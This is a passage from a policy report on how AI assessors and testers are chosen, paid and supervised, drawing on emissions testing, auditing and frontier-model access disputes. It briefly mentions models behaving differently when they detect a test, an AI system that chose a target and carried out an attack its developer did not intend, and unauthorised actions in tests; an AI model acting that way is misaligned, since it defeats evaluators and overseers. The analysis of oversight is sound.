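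On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision, 17 days after the request became public. Butcher attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who was about to give a speech warning that governments could not leave developers to regulate themselves. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about the reversal (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Two days later, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the unpublished framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

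Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. He argues that OpenAI had seen what the government did to Anthropic and was bound to take a request seriously. This is plausible, but it is an inference about OpenAI's motives from a think tank that is very critical of the administration. Developers also have commercial reasons to cooperate, since being a trusted partner can help them win government contracts. But the government recently forced two products off the market, so it doesn't need to issue an order to get developers to cooperate.

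### Alliance and secrecy

Nobody involved seems to have claimed that AISI's tests were poor. It lost access because it was foreign, and apparently regained it through diplomacy. Thailand could recover its aviation rating by reforming its regulator, but AISI had no comparable fault to correct. Swiss medical device makers were in much the same position when they lost easy access to the EU market over a wider political dispute. If governments grant access mainly to allies, an institute gains less from being strict.

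The American explanation has some force. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to attackers, and a government may reasonably want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. Each extra organisation with access also adds a risk of leaks. However, some American organisations already had Mythos 5.1, so the White House was not reserving it for government use. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the *Guardian* that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from AISI for a few weeks removes only a small part of the risk.

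American control can also prevent a race to the bottom, because a developer can't escape it by taking its model to a laxer country. A race to the top requires somebody who can refuse weak certificates, and the June export controls showed that Washington can also stop the model itself. But developers and other countries can't see the threshold it uses, whereas they can read the AI Office's powers in the AI Act. Tech Policy Press suggests that American officials could keep the tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Washington also answers to American voters, and might not hold back a model whose main risk was to hospitals in Europe.

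Quality still matters in this competition. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. The administration might have been slower to restore access to an institute whose work nobody valued. But an institute that wants to see models early must also show that it can keep secrets and that its country is a reliable ally. Secrecy is useful when a leak could help criminals, but it also makes a tester harder to judge, because developers and officials may feel safest with the institute that publishes least.

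Losing access to a model can also undermine ordinary certificates. If Calder had moved Sift onto Fable 5 in the three days between the model's launch and the June ban, Calder would have had to find another model overnight, and any tests Northgate had run on Sift with Fable 5 would have been useless.

### What a clean record shows

Over the years, detentions of ships expose a careless registry, and defaults on rated debt expose a careless rating agency. A careless tester of frontier models may have the same track record as a careful one, because none of the models it tested has caused visible harm.

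Suppose one model in twenty contains a serious danger. A good tester finds it nine times in ten and a poor tester three times in ten, and developers fix whatever the tester finds. A danger that the tester misses has a one-in-ten chance of causing visible harm while the model is in use. The chance that a tested model causes visible harm is then 0.05 per cent with the good tester and 0.35 per cent with the poor one. A buyer who initially thinks the tester is equally likely to be good or poor, and then sees ten tested models cause no visible harm, should raise the probability that the tester is good from 50 per cent to just under 51 per cent. After a hundred such models, the probability should be only about 57 per cent.

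A buyer could better judge a tester by reading its test report, if the report were available. Testers often work under confidential contracts, and the American tests are classified. Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed report on how a model helped with an attack could help the next attacker. But a reader who learns only that testers examined a model cannot know how long they spent on it.

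A published report can also mislead a reader who overlooks its scope. The American review concentrates on hacking, so a model could satisfy it and still be dangerous in some other way. RUSI notes that developers accept that many of their tests use harmless stand-ins for the real danger. Results also depend on "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and organises its work into steps. Anthropic says that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group combined its own scaffolding with a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A tester with simpler scaffolding could have honestly but wrongly reported that the model wasn't capable of this.

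A model may change before anyone reads the test report. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in under three months. It also gives approved users a version with relaxed safeguards, so a test of the public version's safeguards would be of little use to them. Tests go out of date too. OpenAI and Anthropic released at least five models between 1 and 22 September, and a test that was hard for one generation may be easy for the next. If every model gets full marks, a careful tester and a careless one will report the same score. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

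Experts can agree that a fault exists but disagree about how serious it is. In June the Commerce Department considered the jailbreak serious enough to justify an export ban, while Anthropic called it minor. Port inspectors disagree too, but they have shared rules about which faults justify detaining a ship. After the ban, the White House and Anthropic were still working on a way to rate the severity of flaws in AI models, according to RUSI. Without a shared rating system, a tester that reports ten "serious" flaws may be stricter than one that reports two, or may use the word more freely.

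### Evidence before a disaster

In the example above, a single harmful failure would raise the probability that the tester was poor from 50 to about 88 per cent. But a poor tester that examined ten models a year would have such a failure only once in 29 years on average. If the first failure were a catastrophe, the evidence would come too late to protect its victims. The prospect of a catastrophe might not have deterred the tester from doing poor work either, because a firm with £5 million can't lose more than that, whether the model it examined causes £10 million of damage or £10 billion.

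Smaller incidents can provide evidence sooner. In one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, an AI system chose a target and carried out a complete attack without its developer intending it. *Scaling Securely*, a set of recommendations from the American think tank IAPS, calls this the first known case of its kind and a "warning shot". In October 2026 Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research institute LawAI argues that voluntary reports have not been enough, and that governments also need the power to investigate.

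Compulsory incident reports would help people judge models, but people would need more information to judge testers. After an incident, the public learns that a model failed, but not whether its testers missed the danger or the developer ignored their warning. Investigators could find out if they could read the original test report. Incident counts are also a poor way to compare testers, because popular models have more opportunities to fail and conscientious developers report more of their failures.

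Repeat tests measure the quality of a tester's work more directly. If one institute finds a danger that another missed in the same version of a model, the second needs to explain why. Small differences, though, may be due to chance. Nine unauthorised actions in 43 tests is a rate of 21 per cent, but if the tests are treated as independent trials of similar situations, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. A second tester that found only five cases in 43 would not necessarily be less rigorous. If the underlying rate were 21 per cent, a tester that ran only ten tests would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding no cases.

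Rare faults are much harder to find. If a model does something disastrous once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Repeat tests can expose a tester that misses common faults, which would give buyers some reason to distrust its work on rare ones. But good results on common faults don't show that a tester would find the rare ones, which may matter most.

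Public comparisons would let outsiders see these differences. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and their agreement makes the result more credible. But the press coverage of AISI's tests came in late October, more than four months after the model's release. Coverage that late can still affect a tester's reputation before a disaster, but it can't inform the first customers. Inspect makes comparisons easier because different institutes can run the same test, although any errors in the test will then affect all their results. Developers can also train their models to do well on a published test without making them safer.

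A comparison of testers is fair only if they all get the same version of the model, for the same time and with the same access. Anyone can build a biased hiring tool to see which testers notice the bias, but only a few companies can supply a frontier model with a planted weakness. A developer that preferred lenient testers would have little reason to help identify them.

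## Who chooses, pays and supervises the assessor

Governments can do little to make AI easier to test, but they can decide who hires the tester. The most direct evidence on whether that decision matters comes from pollution tests on cars and factories.

### Rival garages in New York

In New York State, licensed private garages test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars.

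Each extra rival within a fifth of a mile of a garage raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, that is roughly one extra pass for every eighty failures. The first rival had about three times the average effect. Garages had reason to be lenient even without bribes, because drivers also paid them for repairs, and a driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return the next year.

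Bennett and colleagues found indirect signs of cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes in a car's computer, which leaves some indicators unset until the car has been driven for a while. Cars built before 2001 could pass with two unset indicators and newer cars with only one, so older cars were easier to pass falsely. Extra rivals raised the pass rate for older cars and had almost no effect on newer ones. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, perhaps because they could not attract customers with a low introductory price.

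Bennett and colleagues accept that their study, which was not an experiment, cannot prove that competition caused the leniency. Places with many garages may differ from other places in ways the study didn't measure. Still, the details fit competition better than any obvious alternative explanation.

The state did supervise these garages. In 2010 it audited every one at least once, sometimes undercover, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The fixed price may have made matters worse, because garages that can't compete on price have more reason to compete on leniency. An AI regulator that fixed assessors' fees but let developers choose the assessor could create the same incentive.

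### Random auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories that tested a different arrangement on about half of them and left the rest under the old rules.

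For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned auditors to factories at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of proper work;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The factories they audited also cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories normally differ), and the dirtiest factories cut it most.

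Because the allocation was random, this is much stronger evidence of cause than the New York study. Some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

But the experiment tested the four changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if auditors had not expected repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might have been enough even with factories still choosing their auditors. Comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of paying for accuracy, because by the second year auditors also had more experience of the repeat checks. A government that copied only the cheapest change could not count on the same result.

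AI is also harder to measure than smoke. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later and get a comparable reading. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Repeat checks would work better for Sift's treatment of men and women, which Northgate can measure by counting outcomes, than for a frontier model's tendency to deceive.

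### Leaving the choice to developers

The largest American developers are about to choose their own auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026. Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that developers have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December.

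Letting developers hire their own auditors is the quickest arrangement to set up, and a developer probably knows which firms understand its systems. But it does not by itself strengthen any of the five conditions for a race to the top. It can still produce strict audits if buyers are sceptical and can compare auditors, because a developer then gains by hiring a tough one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, doubts that readers will be able to make that comparison, since two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Her company sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who qualifies. Still, she gives a realistic example of an evaluator that agrees to examine only part of a system, finds nothing wrong, and turns out to have helped design the safeguards it was checking.

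Non-profit evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, proposes that developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. It also asks developers to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This would make the quality of evaluators easier to judge, because readers could notice when one kept missing what the others found.

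Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's twelve members are themselves too close to the industry, through their staff and through donors who made money from technology. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he finds that the forum's longer rules on conflicts of interest don't cover pending job offers or an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research.

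These ties could bias assessors, but they are not evidence that anybody changed a finding. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer or taken money from these donors would leave few people who know how to test a frontier model. A narrower rule could deal with the job offers, for example by barring evaluators from joining a company within a year of assessing it.

### Choosing from an approved list

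A regulator could let developers choose only from assessors it has approved. It could then refuse certificates from all other firms, and approved firms would lose their work if they lost approval. This arrangement needs a supervisor with the skill to judge applicants and the willingness to remove approved firms. It can also keep out new firms with better methods.

New York's garages were already on an approved list. Approval sets a minimum standard, but developers who can choose any approved assessor may prefer one that barely meets it. The list also makes that assessor look as reliable as the best one. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing how each assessor's work fares when it is rechecked, as European port authorities publish ship inspection results by flag state.

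### Assigning the assessor

If a public body assigns the assessor, the assessor does not gain future work by being lenient. It therefore has less to gain from issuing a wrong certificate, even if the penalty stays the same.

Random assignment also makes assessors' quality easier to see, because it makes their pass rates comparable. If every assessor gets a random selection of systems, persistent differences in pass rates are mostly due to the assessors. In the earlier worked example, the strict venue passed 73 per cent of systems and the lax venue 91 per cent. If each had assessed a hundred randomly assigned systems, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. A regulator could detect such a gap between assessors of hiring tools within a year or two, but it would take far longer for frontier models, because there may be only a dozen or two a year.

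Assignment gives an assessor no reason to work hard. Suppose Northgate gets a fixed fee and can save £20,000 by skimping on an audit. If the regulator repeats one audit in ten, and a repeat exposes skimping half the time, Northgate has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to exceed £400,000 to deter it. If Northgate made £400,000 a year in profit, a suspension of a little over a year would be enough. This may be why the repeat checks in Gujarat were so important, though the experiment cannot confirm it.

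The drawbacks of assigning assessors at random are mostly practical. A random draw could send an expert in medical images to assess a hiring tool, so the regulator would have to draw from firms with the right skills. A developer might have to open its systems to a firm that also works for its competitors. And if only three firms can assess a frontier model, each will deal with the same developers repeatedly and may hope for jobs or friendlier access from them.

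*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, assign them to audits, and oversee them directly. Fees from developers would pay for the system, and the funding is meant to help new auditing firms enter the market.

The plan combines several of the changes that worked in Gujarat, but the fee is voluntary. A developer that expected an audit to find problems could decline to join and hire its own auditor. Developers would need some incentive to join, such as eligibility for government contracts, and even then those with the most to hide would be the most likely to stay out. Garcia and Siegel Singh also worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and they see the clearinghouse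 as a way for Congress to keep agencies involved. But a president who can influence other agencies might influence the clearinghouse too.

### Paying from a levy

A levy separates the assessor's income from the developer's opinion of it. It can also fund repeat checks, which no developer would buy for itself and which can expose wrong certificates sooner. The United States already uses a levy in company auditing, but only to fund supervision. Listed companies and brokers pay a compulsory fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to supervise auditors. The companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

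Each way of setting the levy has a drawback. A flat fee would be trivial for Google but might force Calder to close. A fee based on revenue would come mostly from a few large developers, who would then have a strong claim to be heard whenever the rate was discussed. A legislature could also cut the levy after an unpopular finding. And if developers still chose their assessors, a levy would reproduce New York's arrangement, in which garages could not compete on price.

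### Assessors on the public payroll

Governments can avoid private fees by doing the assessment themselves. Public assessors can strengthen two of the conditions, because they answer through ministers to some of the people who would be harmed, and the law can give them power to refuse a product. But they may protect an industry the minister favours, and a budget cut can weaken them without anyone announcing a change of policy.

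Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in other industries to decide which work governments should do. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most important safety tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, because the information is sensitive, the possible harm is large, and checking a developer's claims is expensive. Private firms, under public supervision, could audit security and management and run tests that need only a model's answers.

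They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this, as it does for nuclear safety. The division of work would leave Calder with Northgate, because few governments would employ civil servants to test every hiring tool.

Brundage and colleagues give private auditors a larger role and want an institution to oversee them. Their four assurance levels, described earlier, are meant to show readers how much an audit can establish. Auditors at the lowest level spend limited time on particular systems and depend heavily on what the developer tells them. Those at the highest level verify continuously and should be able to detect a developer that is actively trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues propose the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

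Publishing the level of each audit would make it harder to pass off a week of interviews as a thorough investigation. But two audits at the same level could still differ in strictness, because the level would not show how well the auditors did the work. The oversight institution would have to check that by repeating some of the work or reading the auditors' files.

### Private regulators judged by results

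*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments use competition between private regulators. A government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show how they would achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would write detailed rules, test systems and compete to find cheaper or better ways of reaching the target. The government could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients missed the target. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

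The *Congressional Briefing* from Fathom, an American advocacy group, argues for a marketplace in which assurance firms' work is tied to real-world outcomes and rigour earns them more business.

How governments pay private regulators matters a great deal. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market using evolutionary game theory, in which developers and regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. It compares two ways for a government to pay private regulators. A *bounty* pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A *vigilant incentive* always pays the regulator unless the government discovers that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

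Paying regulators a bounty for each client they catch cutting corners can reward the wrong regulator. Suppose two regulators have ten clients each, and clients behave safely under the careful regulator but cut corners under the lax one. The careful regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. The lax one catches three clients and, at £200,000 each, earns £600,000, so other regulators will copy it.

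Now suppose the government pays a regulator £100,000 for each client unless it finds a failure that the regulator missed. The careful regulator earns £1 million. The lax one misses seven failures and earns £650,000 on average if the government discovers half of them. Being careful is worthwhile if it costs less than £350,000 extra. But if the government discovers only one missed failure in ten, the difference in earnings falls to £70,000, and the lax regulator may again make more profit. Vigilant incentives still depend on somebody checking the regulators' work.

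This is a theoretical result, and no government seems to have tried a full regulatory market for AI. The idea suits harms that are frequent enough to measure. A government that licensed private regulators of hiring tools could compare how thousands of applicants fared, which would be a fair test of whether those regulators were doing their job. For a catastrophe that may never happen, the government would have to judge private regulators by their methods instead of by outcomes.

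### Liability and insurance

Courts could hold assessors liable for careless work. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, suggested that independent evaluation might depend on exposing some people to liability, perhaps including auditors, and protecting others from it. A paid auditor who skips a test has a weaker claim to protection than an unpaid researcher who publishes a flaw she found.

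The threat of a lawsuit makes the people responsible bear more of the harm and gives assessors more to lose, but only if claims succeed while those people still care. The lawsuits against ship classification societies took far too long to have this effect. Assessors can also respond to the threat by refusing risky clients or failing doubtful systems, much as rating agencies lowered ratings across the board. A workable rule would probably make assessors liable for departing from an accepted method, not for every fault they miss, but there is no accepted method for frontier models yet.

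The opposite mistake is to let a certificate protect the developer from liability. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. If a certificate gives Calder a defence in court, an applicant Sift unfairly rejected should at least be able to sue a negligent assessor.

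Compulsory insurance would ensure there was some money to pay the applicant. It might also make assessors stricter if insurers charged careless ones more. Of the two certifiers from the start of this report, the strict one lets through one bad hiring tool and the lax one lets through five. If each bad tool has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a £1 million claim, expected claims are £100,000 a year for the strict certifier and £500,000 for the lax one. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge the lax one about £400,000 more, but one that couldn't would charge both about £300,000, so the strict certifier would subsidise the lax one.

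Insurers have learned to judge other machinery. Hartford Steam Boiler has inspected and insured boilers since 1866 and had many explosions to learn from. By contrast, AI insurers have short records, and the products they insure keep changing. According to Desai, AIUC, which combines certification of AI agents with insurance, has joined with the American accountants' institute to offer its certificate alongside a standard security audit. The agents are retested every quarter, which should expose problems much sooner than an annual renewal would. However, an insurer may prefer to exclude the worst risks from its policies, and a policy that excludes catastrophes gives the assessor no extra reason to prevent them.

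### Keeping consultants out of audits

Forbidding assessors to sell consultancy to the companies they assess would remedy the problem of Desai's evaluator that checks its own safeguards. American law restricts company auditors in this way. The restriction prevents a developer from disguising a bribe for a lenient audit as a large consulting contract.

The evidence that consulting corrupts audits is weaker than one might expect. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between the consulting fees American auditors received from struggling companies and their willingness to warn that those companies might fail. But those auditors had valuable reputations and faced lawsuits, and a small AI assessor with one big client has much less to restrain it. Strausz's warning that a ban on consulting also removes income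 worth protecting is about an assessor's total income, so it is less serious if the assessor can still advise companies it does not audit.

### Inspecting assessors and suspending them

The PCAOB shows what regular inspection of assessors involves. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and re-examine selected audits. In 2023 they found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in about 46 per cent of the audits reviewed. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the typical audit is probably better.

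Some foreign governments used to keep PCAOB inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than auditors in countries that refused access. Those countries may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that auditors are stricter when they expect someone to read their files.

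An inspector of AI assessors could examine the records of each test, repeat part of it and ask why the assessor left out certain risks, but only with the developer's permission or a legal right of access. Employees may notice things that an inspector would miss. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, covers independent verification and whistleblower protection in the same subtitle. Protecting assessors' employees as well as developers' would let a junior auditor report that her manager had deleted a finding.

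Inspection needs a credible penalty behind it. Assessors most fear losing their licence, but that penalty is harder to use when there are few of them. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002, leaving four large firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters. Many observers thought the prosecutors were reluctant to risk leaving only three.

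Germany's audit regulator used a smaller penalty in 2023, when it barred EY from taking on new listed clients for two years because of its audits of Wirecard. Wirecard, a payments company, had reported €1.9 billion that probably never existed. EY's existing clients kept their auditor, but the firm lost the business it most wanted. A regulator could similarly stop an AI assessor from taking on new developers as clients, or from doing the type of test it had done badly.

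### Too few assessors

Strict rules about independence and competence may leave too few assessors to do the work. Europe's shortage of notified bodies for medical devices shows that this is a real danger. A shortage could be a bigger problem for AI, which changes faster than medical devices do.

But the shortage is not the same everywhere. Illinois will require audits only of large frontier developers, and there are few enough of these that a small number of very good teams could cover them. Thousands of companies sell products like Sift, but testing those products takes skills that are less rare. A government could require audits of the most dangerous systems first, then extend the requirement as more assessors qualify. It could also give new firms provisional licences for simple work and repeat more of their tests than usual.

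Repeat checks can also begin before the industry matures. In Gujarat, staff from engineering colleges did them. Universities could do the same for AI if regulators paid them and developers had to supply the right version of each system. The worst response to a shortage of assessors would be to approve weak ones and plan to remove them later, because by then developers would depend on their certificates.

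### A captured supervisor

Many of these proposals rely on a single public body to license, assign or inspect assessors. If developers or politicians gain control of that body, every certificate becomes less reliable. Competition among assessors offers some protection, since no developer can corrupt them all.

Capture of a supervisor can start with a job offer to its staff. Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB employees who hoped to work for KPMG, or had already been hired by it, gave the firm confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG could then improve those files before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, and several of the people involved were convicted.

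Replacing one supervisor with several helps only if a bad assessor has to get past all of them. If two supervisors each have an independent 20 per cent chance of being captured, a bad assessor that needs approval from both gets through 4 per cent of the time. If it needs only one approval, it gets through 36 per cent of the time, because it can apply to whichever supervisor is captured. Competing supervisors would therefore recreate the problem that supervision is supposed to solve. Requiring both approvals costs more, and one supervisor's mistake will sometimes keep out a good assessor.

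A cheaper safeguard would be to have one body license and assign assessors while another, with different funding, chooses which audits to repeat and publishes the results. A developer would then have to influence both bodies to protect a favoured assessor. The second body should also keep its choices secret until the assessor's files are closed, so that a leaked list like the one KPMG obtained would be useless.
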